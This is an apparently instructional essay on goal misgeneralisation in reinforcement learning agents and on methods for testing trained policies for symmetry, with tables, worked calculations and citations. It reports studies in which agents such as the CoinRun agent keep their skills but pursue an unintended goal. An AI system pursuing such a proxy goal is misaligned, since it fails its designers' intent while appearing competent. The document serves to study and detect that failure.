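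Two studies of maze-running agents show how hard it is to predict which feature a network will favour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour outweighed shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also used PPO to train agents from images, but found that shape usually outweighed colour. Even within that study, an agent trained to reach red crosses favoured shape, while one trained to reach red diamonds favoured colour. A general preference for simplicity explains these results only if we can tell, without looking at the agents' choices, which feature was simpler in each set of images.

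The simplest rule an agent can learn may be the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. Designers can exclude a wrong rule by changing the encoding, but they must first think of that rule. For example, if they remove the compass reading, the agent cannot follow "go north" unless something else in the picture reveals the direction.

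### Trials that put the cues in conflict

To find out which rule the agent learned, an experimenter can stop training and change the maze so that the rules lead to different arms. The last three columns show which arm the agent would enter under each rule.

| Trial | Agent faces | Red wall | "Go north" | "Turn left" | "Go to the red wall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | East | North | North | North | North |
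| Maze and agent turned together | North | West | North | West | West |
| Only the agent turned | West | North | North | South | North |
| Only the wall moved | East | South | North | North | South |
| All cues in conflict | West | East | North | South | East |

The second row is a whole-scene transformation. It distinguishes "go north" from the other two rules but cannot distinguish those two from each other, because both are equivariant under rotation. A policy could therefore pass a perfect test of rotational symmetry and still use the wrong cue. Distinguishing "turn left" from "go to the red wall" requires a layout change that alters the agent's heading relative to the wall.

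The last row separates all three rules, but one arrangement is not enough. North is on the agent's right in that trial, so an agent that had somehow learned to turn right would appear to be following the compass. In another trial, the agent could face south with the red wall in the west, which puts north behind it and east on its left.

Conflict trials show which cue the agent follows when cues disagree, but not whether it also learned the others. Suppose one policy uses only the red wall, while another goes to the red wall when there is one and north otherwise. Both would choose the same arm in every row. Painting the red wall grey would reveal the second policy's backup rule of going north.

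### Place and response learning in rats

Psychologists developed this kind of experiment in the 1940s to settle a dispute about how animals learn. Edward Tolman argued that animals learn the layout of their surroundings, while Clark Hull argued that they learn habits, in which a stimulus triggers a response (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*). Tolman and his colleagues considered three things a rat might learn when it finds food in a maze: to follow paths with certain markings, turn right at the junction, or head for the food's location. They set aside the first because earlier work suggested that rats had difficulty using markings inside a maze.

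Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested whether rats learn more easily to go to a place or to make a particular turn in *Studies in spatial learning. II. Place learning versus response learning* (1946). Their rats started from opposite arms of a cross-shaped maze. In one task the food stayed in the same place, so the rats had to turn left from one start and right from the other. In the other task the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. Rats learned the first task much faster, and the researchers concluded that heading for a place is the simpler and more primitive disposition.

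That experiment showed which rule rats learn more easily when only one of them works, but not which they learn when both work, as in the thought experiment. Blodgett and McCutchan tested this in 1948 by always starting the rats in the same arm and leaving the food in the same place. The surroundings were plain except for a reflective disc outside the maze, which the experimenters then moved to the opposite side of the room. Most rats still made their usual turn, which seemed to contradict Tolman's conclusion.

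Moving the disc is like moving only the red wall, and in that trial "turn left" and "go north" predict the same choice. The rats might therefore have used some cue other than the disc to head for the same part of the room, although the plain surroundings make this less likely. Later experimenters left the room unchanged and started the rat from the opposite arm. This test can show whether the rat learned a turn or a place, but not whether it used a landmark or a compass direction.

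By 1957, the psychologist Frank Restle had concluded that rats are not by nature either place learners or response learners. Goodman reports that rooms with many visual landmarks favour place learning, while bare rooms favour repeating a turn. He also reports that in many experiments, most rats headed for the familiar place after a little training but repeated the familiar turn after a lot of it. Both rules led to the food throughout training, so a rat could switch rules without any change in its success.

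### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on agents in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

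The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a policy that switched at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 per cent. A conflict trial therefore needs a baseline for how often each rule would succeed by luck. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as this baseline. Their agent missed the real coin slightly less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small effect on its behaviour.

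Every level also ended in a wall, so the agent could have learned either to run right or to run to the wall. To test this, the experimenters made the wall passable. The agent went through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it. But its value estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Its actions and value estimates therefore depended on different cues, and neither depended much on the coin.

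Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was later moved, the agent still went to that corner. The experimenters also tried varying the cheese's position within a region near the corner during training, but the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. Going to the corner no longer earned full reward in those mazes, so the training data did distinguish that rule from going to the cheese. An agent can therefore learn the wrong rule even when training provides some evidence against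 it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search for more informative training levels. A second program adjusts the levels to increase the agent's regret, the gap between its expected reward and the best possible. An agent that always runs right has high regret when the coin is elsewhere, so increasing regret favours such levels. The paper reports that this helps reduce goal misgeneralisation, but the program must be able to generate levels where the rules lead to different behaviour.

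Another approach is to look for cues whose relation to the right action changes between training conditions. In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) trained agents to open a door with a key that was red in some mazes and green in others. Their method is designed to find features of the observation on which a single policy can be optimal in all the training conditions. This favours dropping the key's colour, and the agents did better than ordinary ones when the key was grey. The method could not distinguish between the three rules in the thought experiment, because every training episode there has the same arrangement. Sonar and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation may be impossible without some assumption about how new conditions relate to the old ones.

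### Predicting what an agent will pursue

If reward cannot identify the rule an agent learned, other information about its training might still predict it. Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's choices from the sequence of goals it had trained on. Their agents learned to reach an object of one colour and shape in randomly generated mazes, and most then trained on a second object. Some mazes contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. The study covered 298 agents, 108 of them trained without distractors. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

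The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90 per cent of pairs not used to calculate the scores, excluding near-ties.

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten variables instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the probability that the agent reaches the object when it is alone in the maze is

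p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

Simulated training raises p, but a second term in the training objective rewards some randomness in the choice, so v stops rising at a fixed level. The increase is divided between the colour and the shape according to how strongly the network responds to each.

Suppose v stops at 1.5, every shape has strength 2 and red has strength 1. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 1.0 and "red" 0.5. If blue and diamonds have no value, the agent should then choose a blue cross over a red diamond about 62 per cent of the time. If it next trains on a red ring, the ring starts with a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training adds the missing 1.0, again split two to one, which gives "ring" 0.67 and raises "red" to 0.83. Without the earlier training on the cross, "ring" would have reached 1.0.

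The example reproduces three patterns that Brown and Young observed. Values from the first stage persist, a feature shared by both goals becomes stronger, and the new feature gains less because of the shared one. The full method also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters, which all the agents share, to the observed choices.

The table shows how often the method correctly predicted which object an agent reached more, again leaving out near-ties. The middle column uses each object's share of all episodes, including those in which the agent reached neither. The last column uses only episodes in which the agent reached one of them.

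| Information about training | All episodes | Episodes that reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| All stages, without their order | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last stage only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

Earlier training therefore matters, but its order adds little to the overall accuracy. These percentages are for the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the method, so they could overstate its accuracy. However, a separate measure of error barely rose, from 0.151 to 0.153, for training sequences left out of the fitting. Assigning equal probability to every outcome gave an error of 0.368, and even scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices gave 0.092. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, still about half that of equal probabilities.

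The study used one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent once. It placed the agent and the goal at random, so neither direction nor location could predict where the goal was. The results therefore concern which features of an object an agent pursues, not which reference frame it uses. Applying the method to the thought experiment would mean assigning values to "north", "left" and "beside the red wall". Nobody has shown that these values would add up the way those of colour and shape do.

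### When it helps to describe the failure as an invariance

The CoinRun agent was nearly invariant to the coin's position and sensitive to direction on the screen. The designer wanted an agent that follows the coin and has no preference for right over left. An experimenter could test for this difference by mirroring the whole level, so that the agent starts on the right and the coin is still at the end of the level, now on the far left. An agent that had learned to run right would stay near its starting point. Training on mirrored levels, or building mirror symmetry into the agent, would rule out "run right".

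Neither remedy would rule out "run to the far end of the level", which is equivariant under reflection but still misses a coin in the middle. Only levels with the coin away from the far end provide evidence against it.

Describing the failure as an invariance also avoids the question of whether the agent has a goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires comparing two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it pursues some goal and one in which it follows an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, this comparison correctly separated an agent that went to the wrong place from one that had lost its ability to navigate, but it is infeasible to compute in large environments. Checking whether the agent's actions change when the coin moves is much easier but less informative, because knowing that an agent is trying to get to the right helps predict that it will jump over an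 unfamiliar obstacle.

In other cases, describing an agent as invariant adds nothing. Calling the agent that chose the yellow gem "invariant to shape" only repeats that it went by colour. Another game in the study by Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. The training and test levels are not related by a rotation, reflection or other change of frame, so a test of symmetry would not have revealed the problem.

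## How to test a trained policy for symmetry

No rotation or reflection would have exposed the agent that collected too many keys. When the suspected failure does involve a change of frame, an experimenter can measure it directly:

1. Choose the transformation group and write down how each member changes the observations and the actions.
2. Collect states to test, keeping those from training apart from new ones.
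3. At each state, compare the policy's action there with its action in the transformed state, transformed back.
4. Run pairs of episodes, one from a starting state and one from its transformed copy, and compare the rewards.
5. Repeat all this on policies whose results are predictable, such as a random policy and one with built-in symmetry.

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. It is useful when the correct output of a program is unknown but the relation between two of its outputs is known. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a factorial program, whose output for n + 1 should be n + 1 times its output for n. A program that always returns zero also passes this check. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool that applies the technique to reinforcement learning policies, describes such relations as necessary but not sufficient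 for correctness.

### Writing down the transformation

The CartPole reflection is simple to write down, but transformations for robots need more care. If a scene rotates together with the gripper, the overhead image and the gripper's reported position change, but the view from a camera on the wrist does not. Under reflection, the instruction "put the cup on the left" must become "put the cup on the right". If the policy has memory, the experimenter must transform its whole history of observations.

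A recorded transition provides a check. If a deterministic simulator went from s to s′ after action a, it should go from gs to gs′ after action ga, with the same reward. If it doesn't, either the code is wrong or the task is not symmetric at that transition.

Asymmetry in the task can also affect states far from its cause, as with the wall in the five-by-five grid. Chang and colleagues mapped this in a grid world by rotating the goal while the obstacles stayed put. At each state they calculated

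|V*(s) − V*(gs)| / |V*(s)|,

where V* is the optimal value. The differences were large around the obstacles and spread outwards from there. An accurate value network would show the same differences, so they would not be a fault in the network.

### The equivariance error at one state

For a policy that outputs probabilities, a convenient measure of the error is the total variation distance between the policy at s and the policy at gs with its actions transformed back:

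error(s,g) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π(ga|gs)|.

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and 1 when they have no action in common. The table shows the calculation on the grid for an anticlockwise quarter turn, which takes the agent from (1,0) to (0,1).

| Move at (1,0) | Probability | Matching move at (0,1) | Probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | Down | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Down | 0.1 | Right | 0.4 | 0.3 |
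| Right | 0.1 | Up | 0.1 | 0 |
| Up | 0.1 | Left | 0.1 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.6, and half of that is 0.3. The formula halves the sum because it counts each shift in probability twice, once for the action that loses it and once for the action that gains it. An error of 0.3 means that the random choices in the two states would differ 30 per cent of the time, even if we coordinated them to agree as often as possible.

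It is easy to forget to transform the actions back. Without this step, comparing "left" with "left" and "down" with "down" gives a distance of 0.6 for this policy. A perfectly equivariant policy with the same probabilities at (1,0) would also score 0.6, so this distance can't be used to distinguish the two policies.

Total variation is a poor measure for a deterministic policy with continuous actions, because steering at 10 degrees in one case and 10.1 in the other gives the maximum distance of 1. The distance between the two actions is more useful. Some robot policies generate an action by gradually refining random noise. *EquiVLA* shows in its proof of equivariance that the noise has to rotate with the scene. If the experimenter draws fresh noise each time, even an equivariant policy will appear to have an error.

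A test can also compare each output with the average over the whole orbit, as *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) does. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) proves that the mean squared error then splits into the error of the averaged prediction and the variation around that prediction. For example, suppose a policy should steer at 11 degrees but, once its outputs are transformed back, steers at 8 in one orientation and 12 in another. Its mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The average, 10 degrees, has a squared error of 1, and the other 4 comes from asymmetry.

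The average error over the group does not show which symmetries the policy has, so the error should also be reported for each transformation. The horizontal-first policy on the grid has no error under the half turn or under reflections that swap left with right or up with down. Under a quarter turn, its error is 1 in the 16 cells that lie off both axes and 0 in the other eight, which averages 0.67. The policy therefore has four of the square's eight symmetries, counting the identity, and its average error over all eight is 0.33.

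### Familiar states and new ones

If 90 per cent of the tested states come from training and have an average error of 0.02, while the rest are new and have an average error of 0.6, the combined average is only 0.078. The policy would look almost symmetric even though it fails on the new states, where symmetry was supposed to help.

Whether a policy saw the transformed state in training matters as much as whether it saw the original. A robot that trained facing north has seen many north-facing scenes, but their rotated copies may all be new to it. An experimenter should therefore separate pairs in which both states are familiar from pairs in which one or both are new. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* reports that image-recognition networks were less equivariant on unfamiliar images. On medical images, the gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for transformers,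 so convolutional policies should be tested too.

Testing saved copies of the network from different stages of training can show when a symmetry appeared. In the maze networks of Halvagal and colleagues, the characteristic patterns of similarity emerged before performance peaked.

### Paired episodes

Errors at single states do not show how much reward the policy loses because of them. To measure this, the experimenter can run one episode from s₀ and another from gs₀, with matching random numbers where possible. Cioba and colleagues proved that an equivariant policy in a symmetric task has the same expected return from both. Moving the scene can also reveal an asymmetry in the world, whereas relabelling, as explained earlier, tests only the policy.

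Suppose an experimenter runs 100 pairs of episodes. The policy succeeds on both episodes in 70 pairs, on only the original in 15, on only the transformed one in 5, and on neither in 10. Its success rate is 85 per cent on the original episodes and 75 per cent on the transformed ones. Only the 20 pairs with different outcomes help to distinguish the conditions. If the conditions were equally hard, those pairs would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5 about 4 per cent of the time. Treating the episodes as two unrelated groups of 100 would raise that figure to about 8 per cent, because it ignores differences in difficulty between starting states.

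A tester can also compare the paths a robot takes. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) proposes checking that a robot's path changes when its target moves and stays much the same when somebody adds an irrelevant object away from the path. These comparisons can reveal misbehaviour that a pass-or-fail score misses, but they can also raise false alarms when a robot has two equally good paths.

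### How much an error matters

A policy that picks every action with equal probability has an equivariance error of zero, so the error means little without the policy's reward. If the policy in the table chose at random half the time, its probabilities for "left" would change from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.475 and 0.325, and its error would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 without the policy having learned anything more about the symmetry. Errors are therefore comparable only between policies with similar levels of randomness. For continuous actions, halving every movement halves the error, so it helps to divide the error by the typical distance between the policy's actions in unrelated states.

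Small errors can compound. If the error is 0.01 at every state and an episode lasts 200 steps, the chance that two matched episodes differ in at least one action is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, even if their random choices are coordinated as well as possible. The effect of these differences depends on feedback. A robot that turns half a degree too far at each step is 30 degrees off course after 60 steps if it cannot sense its heading, but it can correct itself if it keeps its target in view.

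Large errors can also be harmless. To check whether they are, the experimenter can take the transformed-back action in the original state and measure how much reward is lost. For the horizontal-first policy on the grid, the loss is zero in every state.

*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) also compares the efficiency of plans rather than their actions. One of its checks changes irrelevant details of a scene, such as lighting or materials. If the agent then completes the task in 9 steps instead of 12, the original plan was longer than necessary, because the shorter one would have worked before the change too. The check would not flag two different plans that both take 12 steps.

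Asymmetry is therefore not a fault in itself, but it can be a sign of one. *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024) trained a legged robot to turn while standing on two legs. Ordinary policies learned to keep one foot ahead of the other, which made the body shake so much that the policies failed on the real robot. A policy with built-in symmetry followed commands more accurately and used less energy. The right foot was forward in two of the three ordinary training runs and the left in the third, so the preferred side probably arose by chance. The preferences of many such policies could cancel out if their actions were averaged, so the error has to be calculated for each policy separately.

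A lopsided gait does not prove that the policy is asymmetric. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) points out that a policy can react symmetrically to mirrored states without producing a symmetric gait. For example, an equivariant policy could limp on the left leg from one starting position and on the right leg from its mirror image. *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018) notes that judging a gait usually takes at least one full cycle of steps, and instead penalises differences between mirrored actions during training. This penalty is close to the equivariance error. A policy trained this way may score well on the states where the penalty applied, so the test should use other states.

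### How many states and training runs

If an experimenter can read the action probabilities from the network, one state with an error too large to be rounding is enough to disprove exact equivariance. Nearly every network without built-in symmetry would fail, so a significance test adds little. Statistics are more useful for estimating the errors in untested states. For example, if none of 300 randomly chosen states has an error above 0.1, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the states they were drawn from do.

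This calculation requires independent states. Consecutive states in an episode are nearly identical, so 1,000 states from five episodes may provide little more information than five independent ones. Taking one state from each episode avoids the problem.

Kvinge and colleagues found that 50 images were enough to measure a network's invariance, since using more did not substantially change the results. They calculated their confidence intervals over ten separately trained networks. Testing a policy on more states makes the estimate for that policy more precise, but finding out whether the training method reliably produces the symmetry requires training more policies.

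When the experimenter can observe only sampled actions, chance differences between the samples inflate the measured error. With ten actions from each of two states, a policy that chooses uniformly among four moves will show an average error of about 0.3, although its true error is zero. One remedy is to transform the second ten actions back, pool all 20, and then repeatedly split them at random into two groups of ten, recalculating the error each time. The observed error is evidence of asymmetry only if it exceeds most of the errors from the random splits.

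Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, developed general tests for symmetry in conditional distributions, which limit the rate of false alarms even in small samples. They applied the tests to particle physics, but the tests should also work on a policy, since it is a conditional distribution of actions given states.

Sometimes the experimenter has only a log of past behaviour and cannot run the policy on new inputs. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) shows how to test for equivariance by testing for statistical independence. For a robot, this means rotating each recorded scene and its action together to a standard heading. If the policy is equivariant, the original heading should then give no information about the rotated action beyond what the rotated scene gives. The method assumes independent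 samples, and it can reveal little if the robot always faced the same way.

Logs rarely contain a state and its exact rotated copy. *Estimating Maximal Symmetries of Regression Functions via Subgroup Lattices* (2023) handles this by assuming a limit on how much the function can change between nearby inputs. It then tests subgroups to find the largest symmetry group consistent with the data. Testing the half turn before the quarter turn can save work, because a policy that is not symmetric under the half turn cannot be symmetric under the quarter turn.

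### A recent test on robot policies

*EquiVLA* measured the equivariance error of GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model, and of two modified versions. The first generated actions with an equivariant network. The second, the full EquiVLA system, also averaged its image features over rotations. The test used 500 observations from the LIBERO tasks and eight rotations in steps of 45 degrees. A separate experiment measured success after rotating the objects and the gripper's reported pose by up to 25 degrees either way.

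| Policy | Equivariance error | Success at 0° | Success at +10° | Average success, −25° to +25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 7.754 | 83.4% | 25.0% | 33.0% |
| With equivariant action network | 0.837 | 95.2% | 56.6% | 40.3% |
| Full EquiVLA | 0.284 | 98.0% | 54.4% | 43.7% |

*EquiVLA* presents the matching order of the errors and the average success rates as direct evidence that built-in equivariance leads to generalisation across rotations, but the link is weaker than that because the two experiments share no angle except zero. Cutting the error by two thirds, from 0.837 to 0.284, also brought no improvement at +10 degrees. The error combines movement, rotation and gripper opening in one number, so it is hard to say how bad an error of 7.754 is.

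The rotated inputs were also partly artificial. LIBERO's camera looks down at an angle, so rotation produces strange images, which may account for some of GR00T's error. For the success test, the paper states that all camera images stayed the same, so the reported pose would contradict them, as in a cue-conflict trial. But the paper also mentions perspective distortion at larger angles, which makes sense only if the images did change.

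The version with only the equivariant action network had larger errors at 45 degrees than at 90. The paper attributes this to the rounding of patch positions in its image-averaging method, but this version does not use that method. Another possible cause is that turning a square image by 45 degrees cuts off its corners and blends neighbouring pixels, while a 90-degree turn does neither. Rotating an image by 45 degrees and back, then measuring the change in the action, would show how much of the error the image processing causes.

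### The Lie derivative

For continuous transformations, we can also ask how quickly the error grows as the transformation begins. If gₜ is a rotation by a small angle t, the Lie derivative of a policy f at state s is

𝓛f(s) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹ f(gₜs)] at t = 0.

Nate Gruver and his co-authors developed this measure for neural networks in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. They square the length of the derivative, divide by the number of outputs and average over the data to get the local equivariance error. The calculation doesn't require choosing an angle, and it extends to other smooth changes. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts it to changes in sampling frequency.

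Suppose a robot should move straight towards a target at (x, y), but its policy outputs the velocity (x, y/2). For a target at (1, 0), the output is (1, 0), which is correct. If the target is rotated by a small angle t, rotating the output back by the same angle gives approximately (1, −t/2). The Lie derivative is therefore (0, −0.5), an error of 0.5 per radian, or about 0.009 for one degree.

The Lie derivative can also be written as a sum of contributions, one from each layer. A layer's contribution is the error it introduces, multiplied by the later layers' effect on that error. If a layer introduces an error of 0.2 and the later layers triple it, the contribution is 0.6. If the error doesn't change the later layers' output, the contribution is zero. Contributions from different layers can cancel, so their sizes may not add up to the size of the total.

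Gruver and colleagues found that much of the error in convolutional networks came from layers that shrink the image and from nonlinear functions. In vision transformers, the largest source was the first step, which divides the image into patches. Tests that shift images by whole pixels miss part of this error. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values −1 and 1, and a layer replaces negative values with zero. Shifting the image by half a pixel averages them to 0, which the layer leaves unchanged. Applying the layer first gives 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. A whole-pixel shift would give the same result in either order, but a real camera's movement rarely shifts the image by a whole number of pixels.

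How the total error is split among the hidden layers depends on how each layer should transform. A convolutional layer's responses should rotate with the image, but there is no obvious rule for the units of a fully connected layer. If the experimenter assumes that these units' responses should stay constant, the split will count as error any orientation information the policy needs to aim its action. The total will be unaffected, but some of it will be assigned to the wrong layers.

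The main limitation of the Lie derivative is that it measures only the error under infinitesimal rotations, so it can miss errors under larger ones. For example, a policy might move straight towards any target within 40 degrees of north and otherwise move north. For a target at 10 degrees, its Lie derivative is zero. After a 90-degree rotation, the target is at 100 degrees and the policy still moves north, so it is wrong by 100 degrees. The Lie derivative can also overstate the error under a large rotation. The policy that maps (x, y) to (x, y/2) has a nonzero Lie derivative at (1, 0) but no equivariance error under a half turn.

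Gruver and colleagues prove that a policy is equivariant under every rotation if its Lie derivative is zero at every state. Measuring the derivative only at the orientations used in training can miss failures at other orientations. Gruver and colleagues found similar trends across networks when they shifted images by up to ten pixels, which supports using the derivative for modest changes but not for half turns. The derivative also cannot detect a failure under reflection, because no series of small rotations turns a scene into its mirror image.

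### Learning symmetries from data

These tests all require somebody to name the group. Several methods try to discover transformations instead. Zhang, Yu and Lan (2026), in *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, first fit models of how the state changes, how random those changes are, and what reward each state and action earns. They then search for directions X(s) and Y(a) in which to nudge states and actions without changing the problem. For the reward r, this requires

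X(s)·∇ₛr + Y(a)·∇ₐr = 0,

where ∇ₛr and ∇ₐr describe how the reward changes with the state and the action. Similar equations cover the dynamics. Following the nudges step by step produces a full transformation.

Suppose the reward is −(x² + y²), which is highest at the centre. At (1,2), its gradient is (−2,−4). A small rotation about the centre moves the state in the direction (−2,1). The dot product of this direction with the gradient is 4 − 4 = 0, so rotation passes the test. A shift to the right moves the state in the direction (1,0), which gives a dot product of −2, so the shift fails.

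These equations do not include the trained policy. The method finds symmetries of the fitted models of the task, so its result would be the same whether the policy respected all of those symmetries or none. Zhang, Yu and Lan prove that, under suitable conditions, some optimal policy has the discovered symmetry, but training may not produce such a policy.

Other discovery methods have the same limitation. *Hereditary Geometric Meta-RL* (2026) learns transformations that turn one task into another, and Liu and colleagues' MIRROR learns how a specified group acts on images and commands. Their results can supply candidates for the equivariance test but cannot replace it.

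*Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Fang and Lan, 2026) comes closer to examining the agent's own network. Its method learns pairs of transformations, one for the network's internal features and one that relabels the actions, so that the resulting estimated action values match the originals. But it also trains the value network to reduce any mismatch, so a good match partly reflects that training. A neutral version would freeze a trained network, fit only the transformations, and check them on states not used for fitting. It would also have to exclude the transformation that changes nothing, because that one always matches perfectly.

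### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

A tester can also start from the network and search for inputs that it treats as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call such inputs model metamers. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one layer. Then, keeping the network's weights fixed, they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. They accepted a match only if the activations were much more similar than those for random pairs of natural inputs and the network gave both inputs the same label.

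People then tried to recognise the generated images by choosing among 16 categories. They did little better than chance on images that matched the originals in a network's late layers, although the networks recognised these images as easily as the originals. The same happened with networks that recognise spoken words. Metamers from one network were also often unrecognisable to other networks, so many of the invariances were specific to one network rather than required by the task. *MAME*, a later method, uses human feedback to guide the search for metamers.

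Feather and colleagues studied models of vision and hearing, but the same search could work on a policy and, unlike the discovery methods, would reveal something about the policy itself. Suppose a policy receives the horizontal positions of a target and an agent, which are 7 and 4 in the original scene. If the search finds that (20,17), (3,0) and (−5,−8) all produce the same activations as the original, the experimenter can notice that the difference is always 3 and suspect that the policy is invariant to shifts, without having proposed that invariance beforehand.

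Most matching inputs for an image-based policy would probably look like noise and never occur in use. Searching over object positions and camera angles in a simulator, rather than over pixels, would produce only possible scenes. The experimenter would also have to decide whether the policy is right to treat the scenes alike. A planner that calculates the best action in each scene could help distinguish useful invariances, such as ignoring the wallpaper, from dangerous ones, such as ignoring an obstacle.

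Metamers, like the cosine similarities that Halvagal and colleagues measured, reveal invariance but can miss equivariance. Failing to find a metamer is also weak evidence that none exists, because the search may have missed it.
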